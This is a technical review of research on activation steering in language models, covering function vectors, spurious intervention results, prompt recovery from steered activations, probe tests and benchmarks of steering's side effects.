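In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task with such an operation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. A state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. Each move flips one visible bit, so the visible bits depend only on which moves have occurred. The hidden bit also depends on their order. Move Q followed by move T gives the same visible bits as T followed by Q, but the opposite hidden bit. The model writes down the hidden bit too, which is hidden only in the sense that nobody can work it out without tracking the order. The rules had two versions, based on the two non-commutative groups with eight elements, Q₈ and D₈.

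The edit acts at layer 12, on the token where the model has just written the current hidden bit. From differences between average activations, the researchers estimated a subspace of 16 dimensions for this bit. Let P be the projection onto that subspace, μ(s) the average activation in state s, and s̃ the same state with its hidden bit flipped. The edit is

h′ = h + P(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

The written text stays the same, so only the activation reflects the new bit. If the model computes from the activation, it should apply the next move to s̃ instead of s.

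Intervening on the 16 directions worked on 80 per cent of held-out items in Q₈ and 91 per cent in D₈. Using 16 directions chosen at random, or from outside the subspace, worked on about 2 per cent. Replacing the whole activation with the average for s̃ worked no better than using the 16 directions, and one direction was enough in Q₈ and two in D₈.

Next, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the upcoming move, using items where this changes the correct result. The model's prediction matched the result of the actual move more often than that of the alternative move, by 57 percentage points in Q₈ and 68 in D₈. An edit that favoured one fixed answer would produce a difference of zero.

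They also transplanted an activation from another run in which the model really was in state s̃. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so this activation could also have carried the other run's next answer. They therefore chose cases where that answer was wrong for the current move. The model followed the current move 80 per cent of the time in Q₈ and 90 per cent in D₈.

Under these rules, flipping the current hidden bit always flips the next one, whatever the move, so an edit that only reversed the model's next answer would pass every one of these tests. With a single bit, such an edit is hard to distinguish from one that changes the state. A state variable with three or more values would provide a stricter test.

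Being able to read the bit did not show that the model used it. A linear probe read it perfectly at the edited token in both the original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers, yet the edit left both models at chance. These models are a limited control because they had probably never learned the computation that the edit was meant to redirect. In Q₈, probes for the next hidden bit reached at most 54 per cent accuracy in them.

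The main result held in a second model, Mistral-7B, with 93 and 94 per cent agreement. It was weaker when Qwen wrote its own sequence of states instead of receiving the correct one. Counting only sequences that were correct up to the edit, the next bit followed the edit in 66 per cent of Q₈ cases and 90 per cent of D₈ cases. The final answer followed it in 72 and 85 per cent, respectively. But once the model has written an altered state, it can read that state from the text in later steps, so the final answers add little evidence about the edited activation.

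### Function vectors

There is no known rule for what should happen after an ordinary steering vector is applied. Vectors that make a model perform a task come closest to having one. Given worked examples such as "big: small, hot: cold", a language model can continue the pattern without being told that the task is to give opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the last token.

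"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" ran the model on prompts with shuffled example answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. It then replaced one attention head's output at a time with that head's average output on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raised this probability most, ten of them in GPT-J. Adding it to the last token of prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent.

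The vector for opposites has to produce "small" for "big" and "cold" for "hot", so it can't be a push towards one fixed answer. Todd and colleagues also found that such vectors had little effect when added near the last layers, so they depend on computation in later layers. But they may not trigger that computation in the same way as worked examples do.

Shih and colleagues first built a function vector for their Q₈ model to flip the same hidden bit. It produced the intended next state on 64 per cent of held-out items. Its update was 2.2 times as long as the state edit, and the cosine between the two was only 0.25. At most 13 per cent of the update's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. They conclude that the function vector doesn't write directly to the stored state.

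These figures still allow for a partial write. A vector 2.2 times as long as the state edit, with a cosine of 0.25 to it, moves the activation about 0.55 times as far in the edit's direction as the edit does. A random vector would have only about 0.4 per cent of its squared length in the subspace. Removing the vector's component in the subspace and steering with the remainder would show whether the steering effect depends on that component.

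### Comparing the vector with the natural change

The main comparison used ordinary language tasks: forming the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Shih and colleagues started from prompts with shuffled examples, such as "dog" paired with "gato". They took the last token's natural activation from the matching prompt with correct examples. They measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, then divided the average gain by the gain from restoring the natural activation at the edited layer and every later layer.

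| Edit to the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at the edited and all later layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Natural activation at the edited layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Function vector at its chosen strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the function vector | 0.61 | −0.10 |
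| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

At the chosen strengths, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So steering succeeded without recreating the activation that a correct prompt produces at that layer.

The equal-length controls gave different results in the two models. In Llama, only the right function vector helped much. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the right one, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Comparing the Qwen vector only with a random direction would have made it seem specific to the task.

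The transplant's near-zero result is less surprising given where the edit was made. Shih and colleagues edited layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied the function vectors are in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, so the natural activation was taken before those heads had added anything to it. After the transplant, the heads still read the shuffled examples, because the edit changes only the last token. The natural change may also be small because it is measured before those heads run. The ratios of 77 and 26 therefore compare the vector with a difference that the model has barely begun to compute.

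Transplants in other work succeeded at a single layer. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the last token's activation from a prompt with examples and put it into a prompt that contained only a new question. They chose a middle layer using development data. Over 18 tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with neither examples nor a transplant. The transplant also overrode examples of a different task. When the prompt showed verbs turning into the past tense and the transplant came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time.

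Even so, some tasks don't fit into one activation. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a similar transplant worked for a knowledge task but left accuracy on a two-way categorisation task near the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Steering a task also does not always take a very large vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used the difference of means between prompts with and without examples, at strengths from about 0.5 to 5. Accuracy on the past tense was between 82 and 98 per cent in six models. Accuracy on translation into Spanish was 83 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, the same task and model that Shih and colleagues used. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths. The natural change is also larger here, because a prompt without examples differs more from a correct prompt than one with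 shuffled examples does. An edit's size relative to the natural change therefore depends on which two prompts define that change.

### Removing the vector at a later layer

A few layers might convert a steering vector into the model's own representation of the task. If so, subtracting the vector after those layers should not remove the effect, because what they added would remain.

Shih and colleagues tried this with 14 function vectors, seven in each model, over four language tasks. In every case, early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect. Much of the effect survived only when they delayed subtraction until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. Comparison directions also left an effect on the answer when subtracted late, so the part that survived does not necessarily represent the task.

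This is good evidence against quick conversion, but it doesn't show that the vector works differently from the model's own task signal. In a normal run, the heads in layers 13 to 18 add that signal, so the layers that use it come later. A function vector added at layer 7 could stay in the residual stream until those later layers use it. Subtracting it before then would remove the effect whether or not the vector works like the model's own signal.

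Another experiment tested whether the vector favours whichever answer is correct. The prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the researchers then swapped the labels. If the vector favoured correct answers, it should have pushed towards the other label after the swap. Instead, the part of the effect that followed the correct label was slightly negative in both models, and another part stayed with the same label before and after the swap. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93 per cent of the pairs and Llama on 70 per cent, so the models could mostly do the task.

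These function-vector results come largely from settings that Shih and colleagues selected because steering worked well there. The comparison with natural activations covers one task, one layer and one strength in each model. This is enough to refute the claim that successful steering must recreate the natural activation at the edited layer, but not to estimate how often it does. We also can't tell whether Qwen is generally less selective than Llama, because the task and the edited layer also differed between them.

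### Success through a spurious pathway

An intervention can change the output exactly as predicted without identifying a variable that the model uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed how this can happen when researchers train an intervention to match a proposed explanation.

The usual test swaps the supposed variable between two runs and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Let h_b be the activation to edit and h_s the activation that supplies the new value. The swap is

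h′ = h_b + (r·(h_s − h_b))w, with r·w = 1

It measures the difference between the two activations along r and writes that difference along w. Clamping an SAE feature also uses one vector to measure and another to write. The formula doesn't require the model itself to connect r and w.

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation gives the gender of a sentence's subject and the second controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, with positive values making it plural. "The man" is at (−1, −1) and "the woman" at (1, −1), so both take a singular verb. Now set r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence gives

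(−1, −1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1)

and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives (−1, −3), which keeps it singular. The intervention makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb's number, although w supplied the connection. Sutter and colleagues call such a result a parasite feature.

They prove that a swap like this always exists if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. Let k be the amount by which w pushes the output direction per unit along r. k must be large enough that the gap between the two groups changes the output, but small enough that differences within a group don't. For example, suppose the groups are at least 2 apart and differences within a group are at most 0.1. If a push of 3 always changes the output and a push below 0.5 never does, any k between 1.5 and 5 will work.

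Real models meet these conditions, or come close enough. Sutter and colleagues trained swaps that made a subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B and Qwen2-1.5B. In Qwen, the best swap changed the odds between the two verb forms by a typical factor of about 17. Requiring r and w to be the same direction, a common restriction, reduced the best factor to about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, the restriction made little difference, with factors of about 12 and 13. The restriction can therefore weaken a spurious result but doesn't reliably prevent one.

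The gender experiment is convincing because nothing in English would lead a model to choose verbs this way. The more important example is the plausible claim that a model adding 27 and 64 stores the fact that 7 + 4 carries a one. Sutter and colleagues trained a swap at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B to replace this value with the value from a sum without a carry, such as 18 + 11. If the swap works, the answer falls from 91 to 81.

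A swap trained to change the answer by 10 worked, but so did nonsensical versions trained to change it by any number from 1 to 9, each with at least 96.6 per cent success. The result for 10 is therefore little evidence that the model uses the swapped directions to carry. It isn't evidence against this either, since each swap was trained separately and the one for 10 might still use a real pathway.

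Ablation supports the spurious explanation somewhat more directly. Removing the two-dimensional subspace used in the swap lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random subspaces left it at about 99.1. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may compensate for an ablation, so a small drop doesn't prove that the subspace is unused. The results also don't rule out that Llama stores the carry in some other form.

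Researchers also disagree about which pathways count as spurious. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier described a similar illusion, in which an intervention combines a direction that doesn't affect the output with another that is normally inactive. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can also lie partly along directions that later layers don't use. Sutter and colleagues instead ask whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, but they have no general test for this. Grammar is enough to decide the question for gender and verb number, but the answer for carrying depends on the mechanism that the experiment is meant to discover.

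The state edit of Shih and colleagues is less exposed to the problem because they computed its subspace from average activations in different states and did not train the edit to produce particular answers. They also changed the next move, which ruled out the possibility that the edit always produced the same answer. That control would not be enough for a trained swap, because the swap that changes sums by 10 already gives different answers to different sums. A better check is to train the same kind of swap for a claim known to be false. If that swap succeeds about as well, success on the real claim is only weak evidence for it.

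## Testing whether the original information survives

An edit can change the right concept and still destroy the other information in an activation, such as who an email is for. Researchers can check for this by trying to reconstruct the prompt from the edited activation, or by training probes for facts unrelated to the concept. Either check can mislead, because the original prompt may still be recoverable from an edited activation that no prompt could have produced.

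### Injective and surjective

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. It is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. Doubling whole numbers is injective, since no two numbers have the same double, but it isn't surjective, since no whole number doubles to 7.

Suppose we double every whole number and then add 1. The results are all odd, so none of them is the double of a whole number, but we can still recover the original number by subtracting 1 and halving. Additive steering works in much the same way, with the doubles as natural activations and the odd numbers as steered ones. We can recover the prompt if the mapping is injective, meaning that different prompts give different steered activations. Whether some prompt could have produced the steered activation without steering depends on surjectivity.

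Surjectivity also depends on which inputs are allowed. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) shows that many common building blocks of neural networks can almost always produce nearly any output if the input can be any vector. Prompts are much more restricted because they consist of tokens from a fixed list and have a maximum length.

### Why different prompts give different activations

We might expect a transformer to merge some prompts, since normalisation discards an activation's length and attention averages over many tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this almost surely doesn't happen. For two prompts s and s′, let r(s; θ) be the activation at the last token when the model has weights θ, and consider

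D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide only if D(θ) is zero. If the model uses smooth activation functions, D is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, θ² − 1 is zero only at −1 and 1, and a random number has no chance of being equal to either.

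The proof still needs one set of weights for which D isn't zero. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass that token's initial vector through unchanged make D nonzero. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. Random initial weights therefore avoid collisions with probability one. A step of gradient descent can't reduce the range of possible weights to a set with zero volume, so training doesn't create collisions either.

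Exceptions would have to be built deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector. A more serious limitation is that the proof assumes exact arithmetic and gives no minimum distance between activations, so two activations could differ by too little for any computer to register.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the last-token activations of different prompts. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no collisions, which they defined as two activations closer than one millionth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the most similar activations. This gave over 343 billion pairs each for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again they found no collisions.

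But rounding activations coarsely can cause collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found none in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead, they found no collisions. The difference makes sense, because rounding activations can merge two neighbouring points, while rounding weights only gives a different model.

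### Recovering a prompt with SipIt

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from its activations. It needs the model and every token's activation at one layer. It relies on a property of these models that each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it.

Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model on each token and finds that only "a" matches the first activation. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that only "a b" matches the second activation. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V attempts. For ten tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 1.3 million attempts, compared with roughly 10⁵¹ possible prompts of that length.

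SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it recovered every token after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary on average. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, it made no errors and took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 65 minutes when it tried tokens in random order. Ten of these prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on guessing plausible text. The theorem implies that the last token's activation alone should be enough to identify the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to recover the prompt from that one vector.

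The method tolerates small errors in the observed activation. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens after the same beginning. If the error is less than Δ/2, the right token's activation is still the closest, because every other candidate's is more than Δ/2 away.

### Why steered activations match no prompt

The proof by Mishra and colleagues that steered activations almost surely match no prompt uses the same technique. They replace D with the squared distance between a steered activation on one prompt and a natural activation on another:

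G(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r(s; θ) + αv(θ))‖²

A difference of means is a combination of activations, so v and G are also analytic functions of the weights. Finding one set of weights for which G isn't zero is therefore enough to show that it is nonzero for almost all weights. Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector chosen to force a match at one token. They prove that the activations almost surely differ again at the next token, so imitating a whole steered text would take a new coincidence at every step.

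The proof for the difference of means assumes that the examples with the concept don't all have the same token at any one position, and likewise for the examples without it. Chat prompts violate this assumption because they all begin with the same formatting tokens. The result probably still holds, since whatever a shared token contributes equally to both averages cancels when we subtract one from the other.

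A bigger weakness is that almost any shift satisfies the theorem, because natural activations are isolated points. Moving an activation by a billionth in a random direction would almost surely make it unnatural, but this would barely affect the later layers. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a harmless edit from one that ruins the text, and Mishra and colleagues leave the distance from natural activations for future work.

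### Recovering the prompt from steered activations

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three small models with 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters. They used two steering vectors, one for refusing requests and one for an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations. It failed on steered activations at the first token for every prompt in every model, because no token in the vocabulary gave a close match. The same happened in a version of Llama with 4-bit weights.

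Mishra and colleagues then stopped requiring a match and took the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt exactly, and otherwise got only a few tokens wrong, so the steered activations still identified the prompt even though they were unnatural. One prompt asked how to get ahead quickly in a career. With the persona vector, the model recommended sabotaging people who stood in the way. The nearest tokens to the steered activations still spelled out the original question, and when the researchers gave that reconstructed question to the unsteered model, it suggested setting clear goals and building a network.

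The reconstruction stayed close to the original even at high steering strengths, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose v has length 1, and a wrong token's activation lies at distance d from the right one, in a direction whose cosine with v is c. After we add αv, the squared distance to the right token is α², and the squared distance to the wrong one is

α² − 2αcd + d²

If c is positive, the wrong token is closer only when α is greater than d/(2c). With d = 10 and the wrong token lying exactly in the steering direction (c = 1), α must be above 5, which is the Δ/2 limit. If c is 0.05, α must be above 100. Most differences between tokens are probably nearly perpendicular to v, so the nearest token can still be the right one far beyond the guaranteed range.

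The calculation also shows that SipIt's failure is weak evidence that information was lost. The right token is at distance α because we added αv.

### Undoing the edit by subtraction

If we steer at a single layer, someone who knows the vector can subtract αv there instead of looking for the nearest token. In exact arithmetic, this restores the natural activation, and SipIt can recover the text from it. This works even after the steered model has begun to write, because the layers before the edit have received only the text so far and compute exactly what the unsteered model would compute for the same text.

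Someone who doesn't know the vector might still be able to work it out. If the edit covers every token of a chat prompt, it also covers the formatting token at the start, whose natural activation is the same for all prompts. Subtracting that natural activation from the steered one gives αv.

At a later layer, subtraction isn't enough, because the layers in between have transformed the edited activations. To recover the prompt, one could run SipIt with steering on and compare each candidate's steered activation with the observed one. Mishra and colleagues compared steered activations only with those of unsteered candidates. The method should work for almost any steering strength α, because the injectivity proof extends to the steered model. The distance between two prompts' steered activations is an analytic function of the weights and α together, and it can't be zero everywhere because at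 α = 0 it equals D from the original proof.

### Fixed and retrained probes

SipIt runs the whole model thousands of times to recover a prompt, which the next layer can't do. To find out what a simpler reader can still use, we can compare a probe trained before the edit with one trained after it:

1. Choose facts that have nothing to do with the steered concept. For formality, these might be whether an email is an apology or an invitation, and whether it mentions a day of the week.
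2. Train a linear probe for each fact on natural activations.
3. Apply the probes unchanged to steered activations from new prompts.
4. Train new probes on steered activations, and test them on prompts that neither set of probes has encountered.

The steered and unsteered runs should use the same text, since the probe's results might otherwise reflect the different words the steered model writes. Steering with a random vector of the same length as the concept vector gives a baseline.

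| Original probe | Retrained probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is still in its old form |
| Fails | Works | The information has moved or changed form |
| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can't read it |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too little training data |

With additive steering, we can work out the result at the edited layer in advance. A linear probe's score becomes

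w·h′ + b = w·h + b + αw·v

so every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose the probe gives apologies a score of 1 and invitations −1, with zero as the dividing line. A shift of 3 turns these into 4 and 2, so the probe now calls everything an apology and is right only half the time if the two are equally common. But the apologies still score higher, and a retrained probe only has to move the dividing line. It is therefore worth recording the AUROC as well as the accuracy, because a constant shift doesn't affect it. The comparison becomes informative at later layers, where normalisation and the network's response have altered the activations in less predictable ways.

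*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) extends this to any invertible linear edit. If h′ = Ah, a probe with weights w on h gives exactly the same output as a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w) on h′. A retrained probe can therefore compensate for an edit that shrinks some directions, though training may not find the right weights with limited data.

The paper also tests LEACE and iterative nullspace projection, Jiang's method, which removes one probe direction after another. Both are designed to prevent retrained probes from working. After LEACE removed a single direction, new probes reached balanced accuracies of 0.66 and 0.73 in the two reported cases, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 after removing a random direction. Removing 20 directions by nullspace projection gave almost the same result as LEACE. Chance is 0.5, so some linear information survived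 even these edits on new data.

### What the probes can miss

If both probes fail, the information may still be readable nonlinearly. Jiang gives an example from one training run of a small Mamba model (a sequence model that isn't a transformer), which had learned to track whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed 23 directions from one layer, a new linear probe for the answer was right 51.4 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing, but the model still solved the task as well as before. A nonlinear probe is a sensible next step, but its failure wouldn't be conclusive either. Jiang cites earlier work in which an edit that made one kind of nonlinear probe fail didn't stop another kind from working.

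*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where a cue can become almost undetectable with a linear probe and still influence the classifier's decision. The cue may survive in nonlinear form or be spread over other units, or the network may have used it before the edit.

A retrained probe can also find information that the network fails to use. After Jiang ablated one direction, retrained probes did as well as before, but the models that tracked nested brackets lost close to a third of their task accuracy. A full test should therefore also ask the steered model a question it can answer only by using the information, such as what kind of email the user wanted.

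A probe for the steered concept can miss damage to other information, so it can't replace probes for unrelated facts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) shows this on data with a known correct result for each edit, in which only the concept changes. The experiment gradually made the concept more dependent on the rest of the content, and so harder to change on its own. The squared error relative to the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206, but a classifier trained before steering recognised the new concept every time.

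Evidence on unrelated facts is scarce. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated a single behaviour direction in OLMo-3-7B and found that a probe for moral content remained perfectly accurate, while the model's score on moral judgements changed by only 0.02. Bigelow and colleagues probed several layers after steering, but only for the steered emotions, and they didn't retrain the probes. None of these studies makes the full comparison for unrelated facts under additive steering, so the amount of usable information that ordinary steering removes at later layers is still largely unmeasured.

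### Returning to the request mid-answer

A steered model's behaviour sometimes shows that it can still use the original request. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, the researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered the models with SAE features unrelated to the topic. They set each feature's strength so that a model's first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

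When Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. A language model that graded the answers gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered answers and improved in about half of those, or 3.8 per cent of the total. The four smaller models recovered in under 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. These figures count only answers in which the model openly restarted, so they exclude any that drifted back to the topic without comment.

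The model can restart without detecting the edit, because irrelevant text in its answer is enough to trigger a restart. The researchers took the off-topic openings of answers that had recovered and gave them to the unsteered model as the beginning of its own answer. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 per cent of its restarts succeeded, compared with about 50 per cent under steering, so continued steering makes it harder for the model to restart successfully.

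The reason the answer stays on topic after the restart is less clear. The researchers had the steered model continue from an on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected part of the original answer. On a separate relevance scale, these continuations scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without such a passage and 54.5 for the model's own text after a correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. The rest may be smaller than it looks, because they selected the original answers for having recovered but did not select the new continuations this way.

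The model may still have access to the original request in answers that don't recover. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track after any digression, the share of answers that recovered rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. The instruction didn't repeat the question, so in many of the answers that recovered, the model must have been able to use the original request even though it would not have returned to it unprompted.

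The researchers steered only the tokens the model generated, so the prompt's activations remained unchanged and accessible to every new token through attention. The recoveries therefore show that the model as a whole kept usable information about the request, but not that the edited activations kept it. Steering the prompt tokens as well would be a stricter test, because the model would then have to recover the request from activations that the edit had changed.

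## Measuring damage to other abilities

Llama-3.3-70B's restarts show that it could still use the original request, but not whether it could still do arithmetic, recall facts or recognise a dangerous request. Researchers usually test such abilities with benchmarks, which need only the steered model's answers, but making a fair comparison is hard.

### Setting up the comparison

The simplest measurement is the change in a benchmark score as the steering strength rises. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which steers models towards different moral values, uses MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. At each strength it computes

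ΔMMLU(α) = accuracy at α − accuracy at 0

on 2,000 questions. If accuracy is about 70 per cent, an estimate from that many questions has a standard error of about one percentage point. A fall of one point may therefore be noise, while a fall of ten almost certainly isn't.

Two methods should be compared at strengths where they have the same effect on the concept, as de Senneville and colleagues did with images. Otherwise, the method with the larger drop in scores on other abilities may only be steering more strongly.

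The comparison also needs an unedited model that is prompted to express the concept, because expressing the concept can itself lower performance. A model that brings up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer will give less relevant answers whether it was prompted or edited to do so. Only the loss beyond the prompted model's loss should be attributed to the edit.

Knowledge, reasoning, fluency and safety need separate tests, since an average can hide a serious failure in one of them. Safety needs two tests, one for whether the model answers harmful requests and one for whether it refuses harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first.

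### Twenty-three methods in SteerScope

Yang, Jiang and colleagues combined these comparisons in a test suite called SteerScope (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, October 2026). They ran 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen steer activations, and the other four are baselines, two that prompt the model and two that fine-tune it.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the answers express the concept. Eleven measure side effects: relevance to the instruction, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, maths, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The other three measure how well a method carries over to other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

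Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength by AxBench's overall score, the harmonic mean of an answer's scores for concept, relevance and fluency. Suppose a steered model gives two fluent answers. The first is all about the bridge and ignores the question, so it scores 2, 0 and 2. The second answers the question without mentioning the bridge, so it scores 0, 2 and 2. Each answer has a zero, so both overall scores are 0, and so is the model's average. If we first averaged each of the three scores across the two answers, we would get 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2. SteerScope scores each answer before averaging, so a method gets credit only for fluent answers that both express the concept and address the question.

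The overall score doesn't cover knowledge, maths or safety. For those, Yang and colleagues average the losses on all eleven side-effect metrics:

D(α) = (1/11) Σⱼ (Mⱼ(0) − Mⱼ(α)) / sⱼ

Here Mⱼ(α) is the score on metric j, arranged so that higher is better, and sⱼ is the length of that metric's scale. A value of 0.09 could mean that every score fell by 9 per cent of its scale, or that one perfect score fell to zero and the rest stayed the same.

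Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompted baseline also had a larger average side effect. The best-known method competing with prompting on AxBench's score is A-PSR, which trains an edit at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt. At its chosen strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR produced more of the concept than the prompt did, so someone who needs that much of it might accept the larger side effect.

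The result hardly depends on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in over 99.8 per cent of them no competing method beat the prompt on both counts. With random weightings concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

The table shows some of the methods in Gemma-2-9B, each at its chosen strength, on 50 concepts. Changes are in points on the 0-to-2 scale.

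| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed instruction to include the concept | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| SAE feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Difference of means, labels shuffled | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

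S-PSR and ReFT-r1 had almost the same effect on the concept, but ReFT-r1 lost nearly three times as much relevance. The difference of means lost slightly more relevance than S-PSR and had well under half the effect on the concept. The fixed instruction told the model to include the concept even where it made no sense, and it lost half a point of relevance without any edit. So a large loss of relevance can come from how insistently a method pushes the model to include the concept.

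This ranking might change at other layers, because the best layer varies between concepts and methods. Every single-layer method edited layer 20, about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one.

The damage from steering might also change outside English. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means had the same effect on the concept in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish as in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the prompt's loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect in English to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages.

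In Gemma-2-2B, weak steering with some methods raised MMLU accuracy. Steering by the same amount in the opposite direction gave no gain or lowered accuracy, so the improvement came from the direction of steering, not from a slight disturbance to the model.

### How 67 behaviours affect each other

Benchmarks can miss changes in manner, such as a model becoming less willing to admit uncertainty. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, August 2026) measured such changes for 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy and refusal, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

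They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the vectors that reliably changed their behaviour, 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They steered with each vector at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text fluent, on 96 prompts ranging from coding to emotional support. A language model rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of steered and measured behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the measured behaviour's ratings against steering strength. The slopes form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

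Depending on the model, 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, but a few were large. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policies raised its rating for initiative by 1.09 points. In a small control, random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

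One pattern explains about 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix. Vectors that make the model elaborate also make it take more initiative, give more examples and explain in more depth, and vectors that make it terse do the reverse. To check whether the judge was simply reacting to longer answers, Ong and colleagues corrected the ratings for length, and the pattern remained. However, 43 to 50 per cent of the significant effects came mostly from something else.

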